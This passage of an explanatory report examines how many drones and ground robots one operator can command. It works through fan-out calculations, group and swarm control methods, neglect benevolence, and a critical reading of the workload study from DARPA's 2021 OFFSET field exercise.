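None of these experiments gave one person more than 18 vehicles, and at best about half of those 18 were moving at a time. Extending the results to 200 vehicles would be risky. Crandall and Cummings built a simulation from people's behaviour with one team size and used it to predict results for the others. The predictions became less accurate as the gap between the sizes grew, especially when they started from two robots. Going from 12 to 200 is almost a seventeenfold increase, compared with a fourfold increase from two robots to eight.

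People may also cope with a large team by ignoring part of it. When pairs of operators set the routes themselves in Wang, Lewis and Chien's experiment, three or four of the 24 robots never received a route, and another six to eight received one set of waypoints and then stood idle. An operator with 200 separately commanded drones might leave most of them on the ground, in which case the number of drones available would overstate the number the operator was controlling.

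Most of the vehicles were simulated. Crandall and Cummings state that their results do not generalise to teams with real robots. Olsen and Wood's robots never crashed or broke down, so people had more reason to trust them than to trust real robots. The Pittsburgh simulator was more realistic. Other studies had found that its robots and camera images closely matched real ones, but its users did not have to worry about hitting a bystander.

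Apart from the Navy personnel, most participants were students or other people with little or no experience of controlling robots. Wang, Lewis and Chien gave their participants 30 minutes of training before a 25-minute mission. Olsen and Wood observed that nobody used their robots for more than two hours, which left no time to develop better strategies for bringing extra robots into the search. Trained operators could probably manage more vehicles than these novices did, at least for a while, but the sessions were too short to show the effects of fatigue over a full shift.

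The vehicles have also improved since 2010. A modern drone that can avoid obstacles on its own has a longer neglect time than most of the robots in these experiments, so one person should be able to manage more of them. The search experiments suggest that the gain will be largest where navigation is the main burden and smaller where a person still has to examine what each drone sees.

The tasks were also easy to divide, since each vehicle could search or fetch without help from the others. Vehicles that have to work closely together need far more attention. Wang, Lewis and Chien cite an experiment in which steering two robots to push a box together took all of an operator's attention.

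## How does the calculation change when a swarm is commanded as one unit?

When one command directs a whole group, the fan-out formula counts groups instead of vehicles, so a person who can manage ten groups might direct 50 drones or 500. Whether that works depends partly on the task, because some are much easier than others to assign to a group.

### How the operator's effort grows

Michael Lewis, Katia Sycara and their colleagues describe the difference using command complexity, which is how the operator's effort grows with the number of vehicles, n. The idea comes from computer science, where programmers judge a method by how much longer it takes as the problem grows. Sycara and Lewis's *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams* sorts control tasks into three classes, with an example of each from drone-control software.

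Drawing a search area on a map is O(1) because the operator's effort stays constant as the number of drones, n, grows. Setting waypoints for each drone and approving targets one at a time are O(n) because the effort grows in proportion to n. The original fan-out formula applies to O(n) tasks.

When an operator synchronises an attack by hand, the workload grows faster than the number of drones. Suppose five drones must reach a target from different directions at the same moment, and the operator sets every route. If one has to fly around a hill and will be 20 seconds late, the other four must slow down. One of them may then cross another's path at the wrong time, so its route has to change too. Five drones form ten pairs that could interfere with each other, while 50 form 1,225. A second operator helps less than with independent drones, because the two operators must also coordinate with each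 other. Sycara and Lewis label this class of task O(>n) and expect it to be extremely difficult even with a few vehicles.

The same mission can move from one class to another if software takes over some of the work. If a program could time all the routes, the operator could order the attack with one command, and the effort would be O(1). The drawback, according to Sycara and Lewis, is that designers must decide most of the vehicles' goals and behaviour in advance. The operator can then give only the orders the designers planned for.

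An O(1) command can also be slow to prepare. If a group plan takes five minutes to draw up and an individual order takes 30 seconds, ordering the drones one by one is faster when there are fewer than ten.

### From a sketch on a map to moving vehicles

RISE, the control system that Northrop Grumman built for the DARPA programme, is a well-documented example of collective command. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* describes how RISE turns an operator's sketch into orders for individual vehicles.

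Suppose the operator wants ten drones to search an area of 200 by 100 metres. The operator outlines the area on a map with the mouse and draws a circle, which is the gesture for an overhead scan. The software recognises the gesture and replaces it with an icon. Clicking the icon opens a window for settings such as the drones' height, the spacing between search points and the number of drones. The operator chooses a spacing of 20 metres and issues the command.

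A central program checks the order and matches it to the nearest outlined area. It divides the area into smaller regions, in this case 50 squares, and creates a task for each, so the operator's one command becomes 50 tasks. It announces the tasks by radio, and each drone replies with a bid, a number that reflects how well placed it is to do the task, based on its distance, battery, condition and other factors. The program compares the bids and assigns the tasks, five to each drone if it shares them out equally.

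Each drone then carries out its orders without further help. Its software estimates its position, plans a path, avoids obstacles and turns the path into instructions for the motors. Each drone also continually broadcasts its position, battery level and current job. The icon on the operator's map is blue during the search, then turns green if the search succeeds or red if it fails.

The operator can also add timers, or link commands so that one starts when another succeeds. At DARPA's exercise in November 2021, one opening plan sent three fixed-wing aircraft to scan the site. A minute later, quadcopters began searching three areas, and a minute after that, ground robots set off along two routes. The plan used nine tactics and 14 sketched lines, areas and points. The operator entered it during mission preparation, and therefore spent much of the interaction time before any vehicle moved.

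By the end of the exercise, one operator was controlling 174 vehicles at once, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. The operator was one of the system's own experts, and the team had yet to run a study with other users. Most of the work was scanning, because the ground robots could not judge their position well enough to enter buildings. At times, hardware faults and gaps in the automation left the operator with no useful group command to give, and vehicles stood idle. This is therefore better evidence of how many vehicles one person can set in motion than of how many one person can keep doing useful work.

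### Dispatchers, selections, beacons and leaders

The RISE team chose a central dispatcher because it makes clear which vehicle has which task and keeps radio traffic down. But it is also a single point of failure. If the dispatcher software cannot reach a vehicle, the operator cannot command that vehicle, and if the software crashes, the operator cannot command any of the swarm. Heron Systems, another company in the programme, replaced the dispatcher with software that let the vehicles auction tasks among themselves, so a vehicle out of contact with the command post could still get tasks through its neighbours.

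Even when the operator's effort stays constant as a swarm grows, the load on the radio network can increase. The RISE team first used standard messaging software, but beyond a few tens of vehicles, lost and repeated messages made the network practically unusable, and the team had to write its own replacement. Sycara and Lewis similarly warn that large teams that coordinate by assigning roles slow down as they grow because of the communication this requires.

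Swarms in the stricter sense avoid this bottleneck because each robot reacts only to its neighbours, so nobody has to assign its tasks. The operator needs another way to influence the group. One way is selection, in which the operator draws a box around some robots on the screen and chooses a new behaviour for them. The robots stay selected as they move, so the operator can give the same group several orders in a row.

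With beacon control, the operator places a virtual marker on the map, and every robot that comes within its range takes on the marker's behaviour. The beacon keeps working until the operator removes it. Unlike selection, it doesn't require the operator to know where the robots are.

The operator can also steer one or more leaders and let the others follow. *Enabling Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams* (Goodrich, Sujit and colleagues, 2011) compared leaders, which attract nearby robots, with "predators", which drive them away. In the simulations, the operator influenced the group more effectively through leaders. But when robots switched from their normal behaviour to following a leader, the group's structure changed. When they combined the two behaviours instead, the group kept its structure, but the operator needed more than one leader and the group could break apart.

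How fast an order spreads also depends on whether the other robots can tell who the leader is. *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms* (Sycara, 2016) gives an example in which an order from a recognised leader took 20 rounds of messages to spread. When the leader looked like any other robot and could only nudge its neighbours towards its own heading, the same change took 4,000 rounds. The slower method tolerates errors better, because a robot that averages over several neighbours is less likely to pass on one bad reading.

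### Selection against beacons with up to 200 robots

In *Human-Swarm Interaction*, Kolling, Sycara and colleagues tested whether the choice of control method matters when the robots have the same abilities. They had 32 people, mostly students, direct simulated swarms using either selection or beacons. Information appeared at random places on a map, and the robots had to find it, stay close enough to collect it and keep a chain of radio links back to a base. Participants could choose from seven behaviours, such as moving to a point, spreading out or wandering at random. After 25 minutes of training, each person completed seven five-minute missions.

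People using selection scored about a quarter higher. The table gives averages for the missions with 100 robots.

| | Selection | Beacons |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 779 | 627 |
| Commands per mission | 56 | 39 |
| Robots affected per command | 10 | 30 |
| Changes of behaviour by robots per mission | 428 | 1,027 |

Beacon users gave fewer commands, and each one affected more robots, but those whose commands affected the most robots tended to have the lowest scores. A beacon also affects robots that happen to pass by, including ones already doing something useful.

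The researchers then varied the swarm from 50 to 200 robots, making each robot weaker in larger swarms so that the swarm's overall ability stayed about the same. Programs that ran the swarm without a human did about equally well at all four sizes, which suggests that the adjustment worked. When people were in charge, scores fell as the swarm grew. Going from 50 robots to 200 lowered the score by about 18% with selection and 32% with beacons, according to Kolling and colleagues' fitted trend lines.

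The number of commands did not grow with the swarm because people applied each command to more robots. Their effort, measured in commands, was O(1), as the theory predicts, but they controlled larger swarms less precisely and got worse results. With 200 robots, people who gave more commands by selection usually scored much higher, while with 50 robots the number of commands made little difference.

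Most participants were new to the task. Someone who had helped build the system scored 991 using selection in a mission with 200 robots, compared with a trend of about 570 for novices. That is one person in one mission, but it suggests that practice could make up for much of the drop.

Even so, autonomous programs often beat the human operators. A simple program that let robots wander and stop at any information they sensed beat both groups of participants on the open map. A person would have needed about 225 actions in five minutes to copy that behaviour with beacons. The program lost its advantage over selection on maps with walls and clutter, where people adapted better. More advanced programs, which used simulated forces to spread the robots out, beat the human average on every map. However, the researchers wrote these programs specifically for this task, while the participants had to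 use general-purpose behaviours.

### Fan-out for groups

The arithmetic of fan-out works for groups in the same way as for single drones. Suppose a group needs 30 seconds of the operator's time and then works alone for 270 seconds. Its cycle lasts 300 seconds, so it takes up a tenth of the operator's time, and one operator can manage ten groups. If each group has 20 drones, that makes 200 drones. With g drones in each group, the formula becomes:

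$$\text{drones per operator} = g \times \left(\frac{NT}{IT} + 1\right)$$

Here NT and IT are the neglect time and interaction time of a whole group. They limit the operator to ten groups, but the formula doesn't limit g, the number of drones in each group. With 200 drones per group, the same operator would control 2,000.

The RISE team attributes the gain to shared interaction time, since the time spent on one command is divided among all the robots that receive it. For a group of 20 drones, 30 seconds of interaction comes to 1.5 seconds per drone, and dividing the 300-second cycle by 1.5 seconds again gives 200 drones. An operator who gave each drone a separate order would have to finish each one in 1.5 seconds to control the same number.

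The result depends on the assumption that a larger group needs no more attention than a smaller one, so that NT and IT stay the same as g grows. That is reasonable if the group needs attention only when it finishes its task and the operator has to choose the next one, but not if individual drones need help, as in the valley search. Suppose each drone needs help once every 90 minutes on average. A group of 20 then needs help every 270 seconds, as in the example, but a group of 40 needs it every 135 seconds. The table compares the two cases, with 30 seconds for each interaction and the number of groups rounded down.

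| Drones per group | Interaction time per drone | Total if the group's neglect time stays at 270 seconds | Total if each drone needs help every 90 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 seconds | 100 | 190 |
| 20 | 1.5 seconds | 200 | 200 |
| 50 | 0.6 seconds | 500 | 200 |
| 100 | 0.3 seconds | 1,000 | 200 |
| 200 | 0.15 seconds | 2,000 | 200 |

In the last column, making the groups larger hardly changes the total, because larger groups need help more often and the operator can manage fewer of them. The 270 seconds measured with groups of 20 is consistent with either column, so testing only one group size cannot show which applies.

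Kolling and colleagues note in their survey that when an operator divides a swarm into k subswarms, the effort is O(k) at best. k may depend on the task instead of the number of drones. For example, an operator who wants to watch ten buildings needs ten groups, whether each has five drones or 50. But if the groups aren't independent, because they cross paths or compete for the same airspace, the operator has to coordinate them, and effort grows faster than k. Coordinating an attack by ten groups, for example, could cause the same problems as timing ten individual drones by hand.

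The control method may affect how much the groups interfere with each other. Kolling and colleagues expect groups that follow leaders to conflict less but need attention more often. They expect groups that the operator directs by choosing behaviours to work longer without attention but interfere more. They call for experiments on several subswarms at once to test these conjectures.

The earlier corrections for waiting and for a busy operator also apply here, and they reduce the total by whole groups of 20 drones. An operator who should be busy no more than 70% of the time can manage seven groups, or 140 drones. If each group waits 30 seconds per cycle for the operator's attention, the formula with wait time gives only five groups, or 100 drones. Each wait also delays the whole group, so when 20 drones finish their task and hover for 30 seconds, the force loses ten minutes of drone time.

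### Why it can help to leave a swarm alone

The fan-out formula assumes that performance falls while the operator is away. A swarm that coordinates through local rules may instead improve for a while after a command, as its members spread out or agree on a direction. Researchers call this neglect benevolence, meaning that the swarm performs better if the operator waits for it to settle before giving the next command.

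In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) simulated 40 robots. Each had an imperfect sense of direction, so an order to go north sent them off on different headings. Every two seconds, each robot compared its heading with those of the neighbours it could sense and turned towards the average. If the robots stayed close together, they eventually agreed on a heading. A new order brought back the original errors, and the averaging had to start again.

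Suppose the headings differ by 40 degrees after an order, and a round of averaging every two seconds halves the difference. The difference is ten degrees after four seconds and just over one degree after ten. An operator who gives a new order every four seconds never gets the swarm below ten degrees. The swarm can also split permanently, because robots that drift out of each other's range can no longer average their headings. In a simulation that Sycara describes, only four robots reached a new goal when the operator redirected the swarm immediately, but all of them reached it when the operator waited.

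Neglect benevolence changes the fan-out calculation by adding a minimum time between commands. If a group takes 60 seconds to settle, the ten-group operator leaves enough time, because each group gets 270 seconds alone. An operator who switches between two groups without a pause returns to each after only 30 seconds, so neither settles. Adding a third group would give each one 60 seconds alone and might improve the performance of all three. Operators with a light load risk commanding their groups too often. In Crandall and Cummings' maze experiment, people with only two robots kept adjusting routes that did not need it.

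The property matters most for swarms in which robots adjust to their neighbours until the group settles. A central dispatcher such as the one in RISE does not have to wait for robots to agree on a heading. But a hasty second command can still be inefficient there, because changing the plan while drones are flying to their assigned regions wastes those flights.

### The best moment for a command

Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, turned the idea into a formal definition. In the version that Sycara gives, the swarm is moving towards one goal when the operator decides on another and has one command with which to redirect it. If sending the command immediately would give a worse result than sending it later, the swarm's current state is neglect benevolent. When the aim is to reach the new goal quickly, the condition can be written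 as

$$t + S(x_t) < S(x_0)$$

where x₀ is the swarm's state now, xₜ is its state after t more seconds on the old course, and S is the time it needs to reach the new goal after the command. Waiting pays if a delay of t seconds shortens the rest of the journey by more than t seconds.

A single drone is enough to show how that can happen. Suppose its software sets its speed, in metres per second, to a tenth of the remaining distance in metres, so that it slows down as it approaches its goal. The drone is flying to a point 10 metres away when the operator decides it should stop at 6 metres instead. If the operator sends the new order at the start, the drone takes about 41 seconds to get within 10 centimetres of the 6-metre mark. If the operator first lets it continue towards the 10-metre mark, it flies faster and gets that close in about nine seconds. The operator can then send the order to keep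 it there.

Nagavalli and colleagues proved that neglect benevolence exists for a class of linear systems and wrote an algorithm to calculate the best time for the command. Sycara states the result more broadly, for all stable linear time-invariant systems, which settle by themselves, respond in proportion to their inputs and follow rules that do not change over time. The drone in the example is such a system, as are many simple rules for moving into formation. Real drones have top speeds and obstacles to avoid, so the proof does not cover them exactly.

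In one test that Sycara describes, robots were moving into one formation when the operator wanted another. The best time to send the command was after 20.6 seconds, and 10 seconds was too early. Sycara adds that a swarm can meet some deadlines only if the operator delays the command. An operator who sees a deadline approaching and acts at once could therefore make the swarm miss it.

### How well people judge the timing

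The experiment by Walker and colleagues gives mixed evidence on how much timing matters in practice. Each of the 21 participants used the 40 robots to search for targets under three conditions. One had no delay. In another, commands took ten seconds to reach the swarm and the picture took ten seconds to come back. The third had the same delays, but the screen also showed where the robots would be by the time the operator could see a command take effect.

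With the delay, people gave about 18 commands instead of 28 and the swarm stayed better connected, but people found fewer targets, an average of 16.7 compared with 19.9. When the display showed predicted positions, they found 18.9 targets with 19 commands, and the swarm was still better connected than without the delay. The delay also left people working with old information, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of fewer commands from the harm of seeing everything late.

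Participants also dealt with the settling time in different ways. Some let the robots agree on a heading before ordering them to keep a set distance from each other, which made steering more accurate. Others gave the spacing order early and often, which kept the swarm together and let it cover more ground but made its heading less accurate. The two approaches found similar numbers of targets, and the same team calls them equally successful in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency* (2012). In the later survey, Kolling and colleagues say that operators who gave frequent commands performed worse, but the target counts in the original paper do not clearly support that.

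Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) tested timing more directly in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*. They had people watch a swarm move towards one formation and choose when to redirect it to another, then compared each choice with the calculated optimum. People learned to come close to the best time, and did better when the display showed the quantities the robots were bringing into agreement instead of just their positions. Sycara's explanation is that people recognise a flock because its members move together, whereas robots changing formation provide few such visual cues.

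People can also learn which command to give. In another experiment that Kolling and colleagues review, participants tried to cover as much of an area as possible by telling a swarm either to spread out or to gather. Over 50 attempts, the share of correct choices rose from 60% to 80%.

In the formation experiment, people had one swarm to watch and one command to time. An operator with ten groups would have to judge when each is ready while giving orders to the others. Watching a group for the right moment counts as interaction time. If it added 30 seconds to each interaction in the example, the limit would fall from ten groups to five, or 100 drones. Nagavalli and colleagues suggest that software could calculate the best moment for the operator. The linked commands in RISE already do something simpler by holding a follow-up order until the first task has succeeded, so the operator doesn't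 have to watch for that moment.

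## What happened when one commander directed about 100 robots in the field?

The fullest record of one person commanding a large swarm of real vehicles comes from the last exercise of DARPA's OFFSET programme, held at Fort Campbell, a US Army base, in November 2021. Adams and colleagues estimated the workload of two operators, called swarm commanders, as they directed flying drones and ground robots through a mock town. In the study's title, they ask whether a single human can supervise 100 such robots, and in its first line they answer "Yes!" The workload data support that answer better than the vehicle counts do, and the study did not measure how well the swarm performed.

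### The mission and the vehicles

According to DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021), the OFFSET programme began in 2017 and aimed to give small infantry units large teams of air and ground robots for use in cities. Northrop Grumman built one system, called RISE. Raytheon BBN led the team that built the other, working with Oregon State University and the software company SIFT. Adams and colleagues studied this second system.

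The training site measured about 350 by 285 metres and had 43 buildings of one to five storeys. The U.S. Army's *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program* quotes an estimate that scouting it would normally take more than a company of soldiers. DARPA's staff put up printed tags that stood for doorways, civilians, bombs, enemy fighters and pieces of intelligence, and a vehicle "found" an item when its camera read the tag. Some tags also had Bluetooth transmitters. A vehicle that came too close to a mock bomb could be out of action until a "medic" revived it, but a vehicle with the right equipment could disarm the bomb.

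A mission usually had three phases, in which the swarm gathered intelligence from outside the buildings, used it to locate an important target, and then secured the target. Drones disabled by hazards flew back to the launch zone, where a team member revived them by walking among them with a Bluetooth device. Disabled ground robots drove to a medic if the swarm had found one.

The team used small commercial vehicles that cost between about $750 and $3,900 each. It deployed up to 55 drones and 30 ground robots at the third exercise, and up to 50 drones and 60 ground robots at the fourth. The fifth was cancelled because of the pandemic. For the sixth and last, the team had planned a fleet of at least 250 real vehicles but had 183, including 139 drones.

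### Commanding from a model of the town

The operator sat or stood in a cold cinder-block room, out of sight of the swarm, and wore a virtual-reality headset. *Immersive Interaction Interface (I3)* (Walker, Hamell and colleagues, 2023) describes the display, a three-dimensional model of the town seen from above. The operator could turn, move and enlarge the model with hand controllers. Pointing at a vehicle brought up its battery level, radio link, equipment and current task. A panel on the operator's left listed the tactics under way, and one on the right listed known hazards. The designers chose virtual reality because a flat map shows the walls and upper floors of buildings poorly.

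Most missions started from a plan the team had written and tested in simulation. The operator released the plan in parts by pressing virtual red buttons, often one for each region of the town, so that drones heading for different regions did not cross paths. Each button could launch several tactics, and each tactic could involve many vehicles.

The operator could also call up tactics directly. For example, the operator could order a building survey with two clicks, which used four drones to look at the walls and one for the roof. As in RISE, a central dispatcher then picked the vehicles, in this case the nearest free ones with suitable cameras, and each vehicle planned its own route. When a drone's battery ran low, another could take over its task.

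For finer control, the operator could pick individual vehicles and give them waypoints. The designers hoped this would be rare, but Walker and colleagues report that operators often resorted to it in the later stages of missions. Some targets required a vehicle to stop in an exact spot, such as a doorway. Some vehicles also developed faults that the dispatcher did not detect, so an operator who had noticed an unreliable drone would choose others by hand rather than risk the dispatcher picking it.

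Operators issued an average of 147 tactics per shift at the final exercise, up from 33 at the fourth. Walker and colleagues attribute the increase to better menus and mission plans, which made it quicker to assign work to vehicles. Operators were issuing over four times as many tactics to a swarm that was at most about twice as large, so they used some of the effort saved on each tactic to issue more of them.

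### How the researchers estimated workload

Every five seconds, software analyzed the previous 30 seconds of readings from the operator's chest strap and microphone and from a noise meter. It calculated each measurement's average, how much it varied and whether it was rising or falling. Separate neural networks used these figures to estimate cognitive, physical, auditory and speech workload. The software then combined the estimates with a value for visual workload into a total, and a total of 60 or more counted as overload.

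Adams and colleagues had trained the networks on data from an earlier laboratory experiment in which people supervised one simulated aircraft. They could not train the networks on swarm missions because the weather, vehicles and tasks changed from shift to shift. They had tested the method on several kinds of work, but never on commanding a swarm.

Several measurements were also missing. The researchers could not measure visual workload, so they used an average from a model of the aircraft experiment. They also used an average for speech in six of the twelve shifts, which had no usable speech data and supplied about a third of the estimates. The noise meter failed at some point in every shift. In the five shifts with any good readings, only 21.9% of the data points were usable, and the researchers filled the gaps with random values from the range they had recorded.

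Using an average as a fixed visual value hides both peaks and lulls in workload. On 18 November, one operator spent several minutes waiting for a colleague to launch the mission plan. The operator's estimated cognitive workload fell to about 13, but the total was still about 35, well above the underload threshold of 25. The lowest total in the study was 28.7. The finding that neither operator was ever underloaded therefore means little, because even an operator with nothing to do scored above the threshold. The fixed value could also hide moments when the operator had too much to look at, which is a likely problem with 100 vehicles on display.

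### Overload in twelve shifts

Of the 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1%) were at overload. (The paper prints 3.2%, apparently from dividing by the number of normal estimates instead of the total.) At five seconds each, that comes to about 31 minutes of overload in nearly 17 hours. Eight of the twelve shifts had at least one overload estimate.

The table gives the share for each shift. The vehicle counts come from the study's appendix because those in the main text are inconsistent. The team announced the appendix counts before each mission, so they cover all available vehicles, whether or not they were moving. Where the team changed the swarm during a shift, the table lists the counts in order.

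| Shift (November 2021) | Operator | Real vehicles | Simulated vehicles | Estimates at overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11th, 13:00 | A | 0 | 80 | 0.9% |
| 11th, 15:00 | A | 0 | 26 | 9.5% |
| 11th, 16:30 | B | 0 | 26 | 0% |
| 11th, 18:00 | A | 0 | 17, then 93 | 0% |
| 12th | B | 55 | 25 | 3.3% |
| 13th | A | 74 | 20 | 2.2% |
| 14th | A | 93, then 0 | 118, then 80 | 0.5% |
| 16th | B | 91 | 30, added later | 7.7% |
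| 17th, 12:00 | B | 118, 0, 0, then 81 | 0, 30, 125, then 30 | 6.1% |
| 17th, 14:00 | A | 31 | 0 | 0% |
| 18th, 10:00 | B | 27 | 0 | 2.3% |
| 18th, 13:30 | A and B (only A measured) | 140 | 50 | 0% |

If the number of vehicles were the main cause of overload, the largest swarms should have the highest shares. But the highest share of all came with 26 simulated vehicles, during a shift that the team ran in a hotel conference room because of rain. With 93 real and 118 simulated vehicles announced for 14 November, the share was only 0.5%. (The appendix is inconsistent here too, since its counts by type add up to 86 real vehicles.)

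The shifts differ in too many other ways to conclude that swarm size has no effect. In the shifts at the training site, operator B's estimated workload averaged 49.6 and operator A's 43.0. The missions and the amount of equipment that broke down also varied. Minute-by-minute events explain more of the workload than swarm size does.

### What the operator was doing at the peaks

DARPA had invited a large group of visitors for 16 November, and the team wanted to launch every working vehicle at once and keep as many as possible moving. During the 35 minutes the visitors watched, 70 of 432 estimates (16.2%) were at overload, compared with 57 of 1,216 (4.7%) after they left.

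Operator B started the mission at 10:00 with a plan of eight tactics, each covering several buildings. Many drones were soon blocked, unable to find a clear route. The operators usually gave blocked drones time to find routes on their own, but with visitors watching, B stepped in early. B nudged some drones to a different height, stopped others and gave them new tasks, and workload passed 60 within the first five minutes. At least some of this work was optional, and waiting may have been the better choice while the drones were still finding routes.

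The highest workload estimate of the exercise, 70.2, came at 10:07, when B was trying to find out which drones were still blocked above the launch zone and whether those flying back had finished their tasks or been disabled. Workload rose again from 10:17, as B prepared orders while colleagues revived the drones and changed their batteries. It reached overload between 10:20 and 10:25, when B was sending out larger groups and more drones got blocked.

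The longest unbroken overload of the day began at 10:43, after the visitors had gone, and lasted three minutes and 35 seconds. B was trying to work out how many vehicles were still active, how many were disabled and how many needed new batteries, which a count of commands would not capture.

However, this overload may have been partly a measurement error. Stress and fatigue probably inflated the physical workload estimate, which was 63 at 10:43. At 11:01, the cognitive, speech and auditory estimates were almost the same as at 10:43, but the physical estimate was only 12 and the total was 51 instead of 61. If the physical estimate was too high throughout the three and a half minutes, a corrected total would probably have stayed below 60. But the visual estimate was a fixed value, so it could not reflect how hard it is on the eyes to check dozens of vehicles.

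The next day shows even more clearly that overload did not depend on a large number of moving vehicles. The radio network kept failing, and the team had to restart its equipment several times. The longest overload of the study lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, while B was trying to send orders to 30 simulated vehicles through a malfunctioning system. Half an hour later, with the system working, B had more than 100 simulated vehicles on tasks at once, and workload stayed mostly in the normal range. Simulated vehicles are easier to command than real ones because they always carry out their orders and never get blocked.

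When the team went back to real vehicles that afternoon, B launched the plan but received no position data for several minutes. Meanwhile, some of the older drones started falling out of the sky, probably because of the wind. Colleagues asked B to bring them back, but B could not give the order until the data returned. Workload also rose during this period.

In interviews after the exercise, both operators said that choosing vehicles by hand added to their workload. A described feeling "red lined" when this went on for long. On one occasion, the dispatcher had mixed real and simulated drones, and A had to pick out only the simulated ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger people in the launch zone. On another, the position data was at least half a minute out of date, and A said the team was "flying blind". B did not recall being too overloaded to perform well, but reported physical fatigue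 towards the end of shifts longer than three hours.

These accounts fit the fan-out calculation for groups. An operator can command a large group in a few seconds if the dispatcher chooses the right vehicles and the map shows where they are. When either fails, the operator has to handle vehicles one at a time, which increases the interaction time per vehicle.

### Blocked drones and the crowded launch zone

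Brown and Adams (2023), in *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*, looked more closely at how often drones got in each other's way. Before the exercise, they calculated how many vehicles would fit in the launch zone. The drones' satellite positioning could be off by up to five metres, so the team had to leave safe gaps between them. With the minimum gaps, the expected launch zone at Fort Campbell had room for 206 vehicles, 34 fewer than the 240 the team then planned to bring. A zone they had considered at another base would have been 110 spaces short. Launch space therefore limited the size of the swarm before the operator's attention became a factor.

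They then ran 1,600 simulations, each with 60 drones surveying 12 buildings. They varied the gaps between the drones, their layout on the ground at Fort Campbell, and the number of takeoff waves. Most of the blocking happened in or near the launch zone. Blocking at Fort Campbell peaked during takeoff and increased again 14 to 19 minutes into the mission, when many drones were returning because they had finished or their batteries were low.

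Wider gaps reduced the total time drones spent blocked, though in most cases going beyond four metres helped little more. Launching in two or three waves, 90 seconds apart, generally helped too. In some tests, however, four or six waves made things worse, and a late wave can run into drones returning from an earlier one. The operator also has to issue another command for each wave unless the plan times them automatically.

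The simulations also showed that total time blocked was a better measure than the number of blocked drones, which can be misleading. In the tightest layouts, drones were blocked fewer times but for much longer, because many never left the launch zone and so couldn't be blocked elsewhere.

For the real swarm, Brown and Adams analysed the first hour of the shift on 16 November. They counted 241 blocks of a minute or less, 195 of them under 30 seconds, and very few longer ones. A block occurred about every 15 seconds on average. If B had spent even ten seconds on each, they would have taken up two-thirds of the hour. Most must have cleared without B's help, as the drones kept looking for a new route.

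More new blocks tended to occur in minutes when the team's system issued more tactics, with a moderate correlation of 0.45. New orders may have caused blocks by putting more drones in the air, or blocks may have led B to issue new orders. The correlation was almost identical when Brown and Adams simulated the same plan without B's later orders. Nobody in the simulation was responding to blocks, which suggests that launching many drones together is enough to produce the pattern. The two effects can also reinforce each other, because an operator who sends out more drones to clear a jam may cause another.

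### How far the "Yes" holds

Adams and colleagues give several reasons for their conclusion. About 97% of the sensor-based estimates put the operators' workload in the normal range, despite bad weather, equipment failures and an exhausting schedule that averaged 13.5 hours a day on site. The estimates also rose and fell with what the operators were doing, which suggests that they reflected actual workload. At earlier exercises, the team had seen trained operators direct swarms for up to three hours. The operators' own ratings also support the conclusion, averaging 33 out of 100 compared with about 47 for the sensor-based estimates.

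Together, these findings are good evidence that a skilled operator can command a swarm like this one without being overwhelmed, but weaker evidence about how many vehicles such an operator can handle.

Sources give different numbers for how many vehicles one operator controlled. C4ISRNET's *Contractors demonstrate single-user drone swarm at DARPA experiment* reports that one operator of the Raytheon system controlled 130 real and 30 simulated drones. Walker and colleagues report up to 226 vehicles "under control", but point out that the number with tasks matters more. Neither figure appears in the appendix to the workload study. The appendix lists at most 118 real vehicles for a single operator, on 17 November, when wind and a failing network kept nearly all of them on the ground. On 16 November, B deployed more than 100 vehicles only if simulated ones are counted.

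Hazards also disabled many vehicles early on. By 10:15 that day, most of the drones that had taken off were back in the launch zone because they were disabled, finished with their tasks or low on power. B therefore directed a very large number of moving vehicles only in short bursts. Having fewer vehicles to watch may have made the work easier, but keeping track of the losses also contributed to overload.

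The shift with the most real vehicles (140, plus 50 simulated ones) had two operators, so it shows that two people could share a swarm but not what one person can do. Operators A and B divided their part of the town between them. The researchers measured only A, who had no overload. B launched the mission plan and later reported a higher workload than usual, partly from having to coordinate with A.

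Even in the other shifts, the operator had help with tactical decisions as well as with batteries and safety, because another team member said which plan and tactics to use. Both operators found it demanding to talk to colleagues while working in the headset, but they would probably have had more to do if they had also had to plan the mission.

A and B were also far from typical users. Both had helped develop the system, had been on the project since 2017 and spent three to eight hours a week using the interface. They knew from experience which drones were unreliable and how the route planner was likely to behave. According to C4ISRNET, Raytheon's team planned to train serving soldiers on the system at an Army event the following March, which would better test how much the result depends on expertise.

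The tags made the job easier as well. When a camera reads a printed tag, the software shows the correct symbol on the map. A system that had to recognize real people might mistake a civilian for a fighter, and someone would have to check. Adams and colleagues expect that such errors, or even a few live video feeds, could increase the operator's workload. The team had tried video at earlier exercises and found it little use outdoors, because the pictures were poor and the drones often lost contact.

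The most important missing information is how well the swarm performed. Fan-out depends on a standard of acceptable performance, but the study sets no such standard and reports no mission scores. According to its abstract, the operator successfully completed the missions. Walker and colleagues, who include two of the study's three authors, say more cautiously that the operator generally achieved "at least some of the scenario objectives each mission". They also report that the swarm surveyed every building in play, which is a substantial achievement, but a smaller swarm might have done the same. The operator did not repeat a mission with 25, 50 and 100 vehicles, so the study can't show whether the last 50 improved the results.

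Publicity for the study was more confident. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* answers the question with "Absolutely". Adams is more careful in a university release that appeared in Progressive Charlestown's *And how is this a good thing?* (2024). She says companies that want to use large numbers of delivery drones will need one person to be responsible for many of them. She calls the work a first step towards collecting the data for such a system, not "a final solution that shows everything is OK".

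## Does watching a larger swarm overload people?

At Fort Campbell, the weather, missions and equipment changed along with the number of vehicles, so nobody could isolate the effect of swarm size. In a laboratory, researchers can change only the number of vehicles. Some found that a larger swarm is more demanding, even when one command controls all of it, while others found that workload stayed about the same. The most detailed of these experiments used no more than 24 vehicles and set no threshold for overload, so they can show that a task became harder but not that it overloaded people.

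### Spotting a missing drone

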